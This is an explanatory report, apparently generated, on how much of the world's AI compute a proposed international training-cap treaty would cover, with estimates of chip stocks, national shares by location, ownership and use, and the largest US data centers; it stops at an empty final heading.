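# How much of the world's AI compute a treaty would cover, and how much would stay outside

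## What does it mean for a treaty to cover a share of the world's AI compute?

An international training cap is a proposed treaty limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers and campaigners have published outlines of such a treaty since 2023, but no such treaty exists as of December 2026. It would bind only the states that join it, called parties. A holdout is a state that has AI computing capacity, or could acquire it, and does not join. The treaty's coverage share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that falls under its rules, and the rest is the uncovered remainder.

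Calculating the share of the world's AI compute that a treaty covers requires a count of the world's AI chips and a rule for assigning them to countries. The rule is hard to settle because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third.

### AI chips, training and inference

AI chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of building and running a modern AI model. Well-known families include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. "Compute" is the total processing capacity of such chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) treats compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, with skilled people combining them.

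Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. In training, chips pass a large body of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjust its numerical settings, called weights, until its predictions improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. One training run of a leading model takes far more computation than one answer, but millions of people use a popular model, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference used most of the world's AI compute. Some of the company figures behind that judgment date from 2019, so the split may be quite different now. The split matters less for a treaty than the fact that the same chips can generally do either job. A data center that serves a chatbot this month could train a new model next month, so an estimate of coverage has to include chips whose current work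 a cap would allow.

Proposals for a cap focus on compute because the other inputs, data and algorithms, are hard to control. They are information, which people can copy almost effortlessly once it is public. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A large AI data center is conspicuous because it holds tens of thousands of chips, covers the area of several football fields and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Chips also have measurable specifications, so inspectors can count them and add up their capacity. Very few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, estimated in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90%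 of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues concede, however, that a data center can be hidden underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing.

### The units

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure of compute. Researchers therefore convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, the research institute Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

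That price comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft defines the H100e by 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones. The choice seldom matters much, since a chip usually runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A more serious weakness of the H100e is that it measures peak speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal shares of H100e may therefore get quite different amounts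 of useful work from their chips.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.72. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion of them a second with 16-bit numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometers measure a distance, and FLOP per second measures a speed. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is the number of chips times their speed times the running time, minus the work lost while the chips wait for data. In an example from Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed take 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) and two years to do 10²⁴.

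A cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one job. Three servers with eight H100s each, side by side in one building, make a small cluster. Under the draft treaty, any set of chips above 16 H100e that are in one place or joined by fast connections would have to be in a facility that the owner's government has declared. Scher and colleagues expect states to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

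Finally, a training cap limits the total FLOP used to train any one model. The draft treaty sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the sixteen H100s above would take two years to reach it. Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. That treaty limited the size of each test but not the number of tests. Similarly, a training cap alone would let a country own any number of chips, as long as no single training run exceeded the cap.

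### Three ways to assign compute to a country

The simplest measure is the country where the chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production figures, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The two American figures are close mostly by coincidence. The location figure includes every chip in the United States, whoever owns it, while the ownership figure includes the five companies' chips abroad and omits all other American owners. The full American share by ownership must therefore have been higher than 71% at that date.

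Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out, not the AI developer that uses it. This makes a large difference because OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the great majority of the chips they use. Some data centers belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, and Epoch AI assigns their chips without strict legal or financial criteria.

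The third measure, use, is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) accompanies estimates of how much compute each leading developer uses, but these do not add up to national totals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters around the world, cautions that many of them are available remotely through cloud services, so a cluster's location does not show who is using it. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would make cloud companies check who is renting from them. Epoch AI notes in its work on chip smuggling that US export controls mostly permit Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to limits on the purpose and checks against sanctions lists.

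The measures can differ widely if, for example, an American cloud company builds a data center in Malaysia with 100,000 H100e and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer.

| Measure | Country the site counts for | Law that follows this measure | State that would have to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Malaysia | Territorial law | Malaysia |
| Who owns them | United States | Company law, applied to the owner | United States |
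| Who uses them | China | Company law, applied to the customer | China |

Suppose an American company owns a data center in Malaysia, and a Chinese company trains models there. If the United States and China sign a treaty and Malaysia does not, the data center is inside the treaty by ownership and by use but outside it by location. If the United States and Malaysia sign and China does not, the data center is inside by location and by ownership, but the models trained there belong to a company from a country outside the treaty. National shares also add up correctly only when they all use the same measure. Adding an American total by ownership to a Malaysian total by location counts this data center twice, while adding an American total by location to a Malaysian total by ownership misses it.

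### What each kind of law can reach

Territorial law applies to chips based on where they are. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, each party would forbid oversized training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" and, within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, submit a register of its clusters listing the location, type and number of chips. If Malaysia were a party, Malaysian officials could enforce these rules at the hypothetical site, whatever the nationality of the owner or customer. Otherwise, treaty inspectors would have no right to enter the building.

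A country can use company law to regulate chips through their owner. The United States could order its cloud company to refuse forbidden training runs abroad as well as at home, and the company could comply by cutting off customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a suitable scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and compute providers check the notification before they grant access. The weak point is proof, because without Malaysia's consent American regulators would depend on the company's own records. Negotiators would also need to settle whether a data center abroad, perhaps in the hands of a local subsidiary, counts as "within" the jurisdiction of the parent company's home state.

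As a party to the treaty, China could use company law to forbid its developers to break the cap anywhere in the world. Enforcement would be even harder, because Chinese officials would control neither the data centers its developers rent abroad nor the companies that run them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says developers could defeat verification that relies on tracing hardware by renting compute in other jurisdictions.

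Supply contracts and export rules apply when chips are sold. A state whose companies design or manufacture chips can block a delivery, or allow it on condition that the buyer registers the chips and admits inspectors, even if the buyer's country has not joined the treaty. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories use export controls to restrict non-signatories' access to high-end hardware. The draft treaty would bar parties from selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without authorization and tracking. Taiwan is very important here, but its diplomatic position complicates its joining any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Controlling sales is a powerful way to limit the chips a holdout can get in the future, but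 it does little about those it already has.

### Stock and flow

The stock is all the compute that exists at a given date, and the flow is the compute added over a given period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. For the flow, Epoch AI reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

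The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total stock of compute grew faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of the difference is probably due to a surge of sales in 2023, which only the longer period includes. Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips from its running total because it considers their effect small while sales grow so fast. The total also includes some chips that are not yet switched on.

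If sales keep growing 2.5-fold every year, the latest twelve months account for 60% of all compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5) and the latest two years for 84%. A treaty that applied only to new chips would therefore cover 60% of compute after one year and 84% after two, provided that every new chip came under the rules. But the number of uncovered chips would barely change. If such a treaty had taken effect in January 2026, about 15 million H100e would have stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues reject the new-chips-only approach because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as on their share of the total.

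### The share covered and the remainder that matters

Any group of parties raises two questions: what share of the world's AI compute their treaty would cover, and how much compute outside it would be enough to defeat the cap. A treaty could cover a very large share and still leave enough outside to defeat the cap. For example, a treaty that covered 99% of a stock of 15 million H100e would leave 150,000 H100e uncovered. If one owner linked all of that into a single cluster and ran it as efficiently as the sixteen H100s in the earlier example, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. The invented site in Malaysia, with less than 1% of the stock, would need less than three hours.

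The result depends heavily on how high the cap is. The same 150,000 H100e would need about eleven weeks to reach a cap a thousand times higher. The result also depends on how the compute outside the treaty is distributed. Thousands of small sites in dozens of countries are much harder to use for one training run than a single large data center, at least while training across distant sites remains inefficient. Because a cap limits total operations and not speed, a holdout with too few chips to exceed it in a month may still exceed it in a year.

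## How do researchers estimate where AI chips are?

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, and no public register shows where the chips go. Researchers infer both from indirect evidence such as company accounts, customs records, press reports and satellite images. They use five main methods, and Epoch AI has tried all of them. Many published figures come from this one institute, so two reports may give the same national share only because both took it from the same database.

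| Method | Inputs | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Company revenue, chip prices, analysts' estimates | World total, by chip designer | Companies keep prices and product mix private |
| Owners | The sales count, company disclosures, analysts' estimates | Compute held by each large company or group of buyers | Smuggled chips count for the wrong owner |
| Cluster lists | News articles, research papers, public rankings | Size and location of known clusters | Most clusters are missing |
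| Customs records | Trade data, domestic production | Compute that ended up in each country | Goods pass through third countries or under the wrong code |
| Satellite images and power | Images, building permits | Capacity of single sites | Images do not show which chips are inside |

### Chip sales inferred from company accounts

For companies that sell AI chips on the open market, researchers estimate how many were sold by dividing revenue by price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how this works for Nvidia and its competitor AMD. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data center division, which sells both AI chips and ordinary server processors. In the third quarter of 2025 the division took in $4.34 billion, of which the paper attributes very roughly $2 billion to AI chips. The paper relies mainly on AMD's statement that its AI chips earned more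 than $5 billion in 2024.

The next step is to convert revenue into a number of chips. If AMD had earned the whole $2 billion from its newer MI350X, at $22,000 to $25,000 each, it would have sold 80,000 to 91,000 chips. If it had earned the same amount from the older MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, it would have sold 133,000 to 200,000. AMD sells a mixture and does not publish the proportions, so You and colleagues set a plausible range for each unknown and run a Monte Carlo simulation. In the simulation, a computer repeatedly picks a random value from every range and calculates the number of chips. The median result is their estimate, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain it is.

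Researchers need a different approach for Google because it designs its own TPUs and buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom's managers have told investors that custom AI processors bring in 65–70% of the company's AI chip revenue, or $8–8.5 billion of the $12.2 billion it earned in the 2024 financial year. You et al. estimate Google's share of this from press reports, then divide it by a price per TPU, which they calculate from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

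Amazon keeps its Trainium chips and rents out their use, so there is no sales revenue from which to estimate their number. You and colleagues start from two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, which together held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, partly because Amazon's revenue from renting them out grew 150% in the quarter after the two sites began operating on a large scale. They therefore estimate a total of 2.5 million chips (range 2 to 3 million), or about 1.7 million H100e.

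Researchers rely on outside analysts to estimate Huawei's production, and the analysts disagree. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while You and colleagues settled on about 800,000. They suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would leave out those Huawei made with parts from TSMC.

Most of Epoch AI's estimates for a given chip and period could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments for two generations of chips. This makes the world total much more reliable, since Epoch AI attributes more than 60% of all AI compute to Nvidia. The Amazon figures are the least reliable. The count also leaves out smaller chip designers, and it starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the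 others. The missing early years matter little because sales have grown so fast.

### The world total

The sales method gives a world total but doesn't show where the chips are. Stanford University's AI Index puts the total at 17.1 million H100e. Epoch AI counted at least 15 million in January 2026, and estimates had reached about 20 million by May.

These totals lag behind the real stock because researchers have to wait for companies to publish their accounts. When Epoch AI calculated its growth rate in late October 2026, Nvidia's latest results covered a quarter that had ended in July. Other figures also suggest that 15 million was too low for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's report on chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), equates nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e with about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself, which puts China's legal and domestic compute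 at about 1.2 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, that compute was just over 5% of the world total, so the world total would have been more than 20 million H100e.

If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did up to mid-2026, a stock of 15–20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would grow to 39–52 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing, which would lower this projection, but those signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

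### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides the sales count among large companies and groups of customers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Custom chips are easy to assign. For example, Google was the only direct buyer of its TPUs until 2026, so all earlier TPUs belong to Google. Nvidia's chips are harder because Nvidia sells to thousands of customers and names few of them.

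Researchers group together all Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, without a breakdown by company. This group leaves out smuggled chips. Nvidia sold those chips, so they are still in the world total, but the method counts them as belonging to buyers elsewhere. This makes China's share too low and other countries' share too high. *Diversion and resale* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the world stock is 15 to 20 million H100e, counting the median amount as China's would raise its share by 3–4 percentage points.

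Researchers can check for hidden chips by estimating demand. ChinaTalk published two independent calculations for China. The first added up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented abroad. The second estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, and the total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent from other owners.

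### Lists of known clusters

The most widely quoted national shares of AI compute are 75% for the United States and 15% for China. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and its accompanying database, which lists more than 500 clusters. To build the database, Epoch AI ran automated Google searches covering 2019 to 2025 for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract cluster names from the articles. The researchers added entries from public rankings and from websites that rent out GPUs. They then searched by hand for each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date, and calculated its computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip.

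This method finds only the clusters that someone has written about. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 10–20% of the performance of the world's existing GPU clusters in March 2025. The United States had 75% of the capacity in the database. If the database covered 15% of world capacity, those American clusters would make up about 11% of the world total, and the location of the other 85% would be unknown. In principle, the true American share could then be anywhere between 11% and 96%.

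Epoch AI believes the sample is broadly representative, which would make the real uncertainty much smaller. Outsiders can't easily test this for China, because the public version of the database removes the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their sizes to one significant figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because the list is incomplete and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque.

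Others have repeated the figures without these caveats. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese banking group MUFG, includes a pie chart that gives the United States 75% of global AI computing power and China 15%. IFP, an American policy institute, also puts the American share at roughly 75%. A later estimate from customs records is close to that figure for the United States, at 72%, but lower for China, at about 10%. Epoch AI has since deprecated the cluster database and refers readers to its newer data on individual sites.

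### Customs records and domestic production

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, relies on the fact that companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Packaging joins a processor to its memory and prepares it for mounting in a server. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this lets researchers follow the chips through customs records as they leave the island. Trade data omit chips that a country produces for itself, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of domestic production, which matters mainly for China.

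Counting chips alone would overstate China's share of the world's AI compute. 何 notes that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it depends more on less powerful chips. An average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of an average chip elsewhere. Researchers who use customs records have to work out which chip models a shipment contained, as well as how many chips.

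Customs codes do not match AI hardware neatly. The Federal Reserve compared U.S. and Taiwanese records of trade between the two in July 2025, under three codes that cover AI servers and their parts. The total was roughly $13 billion. American officials filed most of it under one code, but Taiwanese officials recorded larger amounts under each of the other two. A researcher who followed only one code would get a very different figure from each side, so the Federal Reserve's economists add the three together.

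Trade codes for chips alone miss even more. The United States reported importing $40 billion worth of chips in 2023, about 3% of world chip imports, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) by the American think tank AEI. Together with domestic production, this accounts for only about half of the chips the country uses. Many of the rest probably arrive inside finished products, such as servers, which have their own codes.

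Chips often move on from the first country they reach, which is a larger problem for estimating national shares. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of all American trade in goods for AI infrastructure, and that Mexico is important for both imports and exports. Parts may cross the same border more than once before a server reaches its data center. If researchers add up shipments without subtracting exports, they count some chips twice.

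Smugglers exploit the same weakness. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Researchers who used only the Malaysian figures would count more than $3 billion of servers as being in Malaysia when they had probably gone to China. This comparison works only if at least one of the two countries records the goods correctly.

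Despite these problems, customs records are best suited to a treaty that applies to chips by location. In principle, they cover the whole world, whether or not a company has announced its data center.

### Satellite images and the power capacity of single sites

The last method estimates the number of chips from the data centers that house them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of the construction, power capacity and compute of individual sites, compiled from satellite images and building permits. A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center uses about twice as much power as its chips alone. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 71,000 H100s.

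When researchers estimate a data center's compute from its power capacity, the main uncertainty is which chips it contains, since newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, the compute that the largest sites get from each watt increases by about 40% a year, so an estimate for this year's largest site that assumed last year's chips would be about 30% too low. Company statements can help researchers check which chips a site uses and how many. For the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, an estimate by You and colleagues of one million Trainium2 chips matched Amazon's own claim.

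In September 2026 the database contained 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, a much larger share than the old cluster list covered. It is still not a sound basis for estimating national shares, because the missing 56% is probably mostly in smaller sites, and researchers will find it easier to cover countries that publish building permits. The concentration would help inspectors, who could watch almost half of the world's AI compute at 86 sites.

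### A ranking with more compute than the world has

TRG, a data center company, has published a ranking of countries that lists the United States at 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates at more than 23 million. Their combined total of almost 63 million is at least three times the world total at the end of 2025, and more than the 39 to 52 million expected worldwide by the end of 2026 if current growth continues.

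The figure for the Emirates is the less plausible of the two. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, all other countries together have 28%, which is at most about 15 million H100e even at the end of 2026. To reach that figure, the Emirates would also need about 77 data centers the size of the New Carlisle site, which was the largest in the world in June 2025 and had about 300,000 H100e according to Epoch AI.

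TRG almost certainly counted planned clusters. A list of working clusters always misses some, so its total should be lower than the world total. Epoch AI's 2025 list covered only 10–20% of the world total. A total several times too high must include chips that nobody has installed. This mistake is easy to make with public data because Epoch AI's database lists planned clusters, some with plans extending to 2030, alongside working ones, and only a status label separates them. Companies often announce a site's final size years before they buy the chips, and they may build less than they announced or nothing at all.

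Counting planned clusters as existing compute would badly distort an estimate of a treaty's coverage. By TRG's figures, a treaty without the Emirates would leave more than 23 million H100e outside, and negotiators might conclude that no cap could work without that one country. Planned clusters are relevant to how much the compute outside a treaty could grow, but they aren't part of the current stock.

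### How the unit changes the answer

National shares also depend on how researchers measure a chip's speed. Epoch AI's sales count uses 8-bit operations, while the Federal Reserve's analysis of clusters uses 16-bit ones. Most chips get the same rating either way, including Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.8 H100e. But the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some chips are no faster. Those chips count for half as many H100e in 8-bit data as in 16-bit data, so a country with many of them would have a larger share in 16-bit data.

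Uncertainty about a chip's real speed can matter more than the choice between measuring it at 8 or 16 bits. Published 16-bit speeds for the older Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. Two researchers who agreed on the number of 910Bs could still differ by about 40% on how much compute the chips provide.

Measuring useful work instead of peak speed changes the shares much more. Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI model works through a long task, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*). Each request in the test has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones. The score therefore reflects memory and the links between chips, which H100e leave out.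 Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200, a far larger gap than in 8-bit operations.

In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, had 50% of the world's peak 8-bit compute but 73% of its capacity on the index. All other chips had the remaining 27% of the index. A country with 10% of the world's 8-bit compute would therefore have about 5.4% of the index if it had no Blackwell chips and its chips were typical of the other generations and brands, and 14.6% if it had only Blackwell chips. American export controls restrict what China can buy, so using the index instead of peak 8-bit compute probably lowers China's share and raises that of the United States.

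The inference index ignores differences in software, and when researchers tested the GB300 with the Chinese model Kimi K3, it achieved only about half the predicted speed. The index is less useful than H100e for estimating how soon a holdout could break a training cap, because the cap is set in FLOP. It is better for estimating how many copies of an existing model a country could run, which a training cap would not restrict.

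## How much of the world's AI compute is in the United States?

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. The American share is growing, so it is higher among recent chips than among all existing chips.

### The share by location

The American share of new compute was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. These figures are secondhand, but arithmetic shows that they fit the published total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100e, three times as much as a year earlier. If the total then grew 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 32 million in June 2026.

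| Period | Compute added worldwide (H100e) | American share | Compute added in the United States (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 6.7 million | 60–63% | 4.1 million |
| 2025 | 13.3 million | 72% | 9.6 million |
| January–June 2026 | 12.2 million | 78% | 9.5 million |
| Total | 32.2 million | 72% | 23.2 million |

The match suggests that the newsletter copied the figures correctly. It is not independent evidence that they are right, because the total and the yearly shares come from the same customs data.

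On these numbers, the United States had about 69% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it kept receiving 78% of new chips, its share would reach about 74% by the end of 2026. One probable reason for the rise is that the largest American technology companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Another is American export controls on chip sales to China.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated from its cluster list that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in March 2025. The customs figures imply that the American share was only a little above 60% at the time, probably because the list missed more of the compute outside the United States than inside it. The actual share has since risen to about 75%, so the older estimate matches the current share but does not confirm it.

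### The share by ownership

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of it from its own TPUs. Meta had roughly 2.3 million H100e, which leaves about 35% of the world total for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. Part of the rise may come from gaps in the data, because the estimate omits Google's TPUs from before 2023, which would have been a larger share of the world total in early 2024 than they are now.

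The ownership figure nearly equals the location figure, but it includes the five companies' chips abroad and ends in December 2025, while the location figure runs to June 2026. Epoch AI notes that large American cloud companies fairly often build data centers abroad, but it does not estimate how much of their compute is there.

Comparing ownership with location at the end of 2025 gives a rough minimum for American-owned compute abroad. The five companies owned about 14.2 million H100e, and the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 more at its two main sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Together these six American companies had about 14.8 million H100e, but the United States had only about 13.7 million in total. If both estimates are correct, at least 1 million H100e of American-owned compute, or about 5% of the world total, was abroad. The real amount is probably larger, since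 the calculation leaves out smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave and assumes that foreigners owned no chips in the United States. But the estimates are uncertain, and an error of 10% in either one could double the difference or erase it.

A data center can be in one country while its owner or users are based in another. Epoch AI lists a data center in Batam, Indonesia, where Oracle had about 84,000 H100e in May 2026. At Sines in Portugal, Microsoft uses chips that belong to Nscale, a British company. Foreign companies also use or own sites in the United States. The Emirati company G42 is among the users of a site at Lake Mariner in New York State, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is the listed owner of two American sites planned for OpenAI, though neither site had any working chips in early 2026.

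American company law could therefore reach Oracle's chips in Batam, but at Sines it could bind only Microsoft, as the customer.

### How much compute the leading developers use

OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company had disclosed that its data centers' power capacity was 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100e by estimating which generations of Nvidia chips the data centers contained. An estimate based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 gave a similar result.

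The range of 10–15% for OpenAI's share comes mostly from uncertainty about the world total. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but new chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay averaged three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it averaged six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

Anthropic probably had somewhat more than 1 million H100e and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI together used about 20–30% of the world's operating compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add as much as 5 percentage points. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are harder to assess because the companies do not publish how they divide their chips. Epoch AI's first guess is that each laboratory uses half of its parent's compute, or about 15% of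 the world total for the two together. All five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, including what they used for research and serving customers as well as for training.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a more detailed set of estimates, also covers these five developers first, on the grounds that they had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. All five are American. The estimates for Google and Meta remain the least certain.

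Most of the other chips do work that a training cap would not restrict. Meta uses large neural networks to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and outside analysts estimated that such systems used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025. Google reports that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Smaller developers, image and video generators, and companies that run freely downloadable models probably account for much of the rest, although Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown.

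A regulator who monitored only the five leading developers would therefore miss more than half of the chips. But the developers' share may grow quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without an enormous increase in spending on chips.

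Compute can also pass from one developer to another without any chips moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second site for a reported price of up to $15 billion a year. A register of owners would not show that a different company could now train models at Colossus 1.

### The largest sites

The largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formed from xAI and SpaceX. Epoch AI estimated in late November 2026 that it had about 1.5 million H100e. The next four largest are also in the United States.

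| Site | Owner | Users | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

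IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment need another 20–50%. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, so the computers at Colossus 2 can draw about one and a half times as much.

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about 20% less compute, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. An inspector who knew only each site's power capacity would wrongly conclude that New Carlisle had more compute.

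The five sites together have about 4.9 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the 39 to 52 million expected worldwide by the end of 2026. No site has close to a majority of American compute, and a site may not use all its chips for one training run.

The ranking changes quickly. In August 2024 the largest site, a Google data center in Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100e, so the record has grown about 18-fold in 27 months. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first by power and Colossus 2 second, with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2. With a margin this wide, the order of the smaller four sites could easily be wrong.

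The five largest sites that companies plan to complete by 2028 are also all in the United States. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with a planned capacity of 2,263 megawatts, nearly twice the present capacity of Colossus 2.

### What American dominance means for a cap

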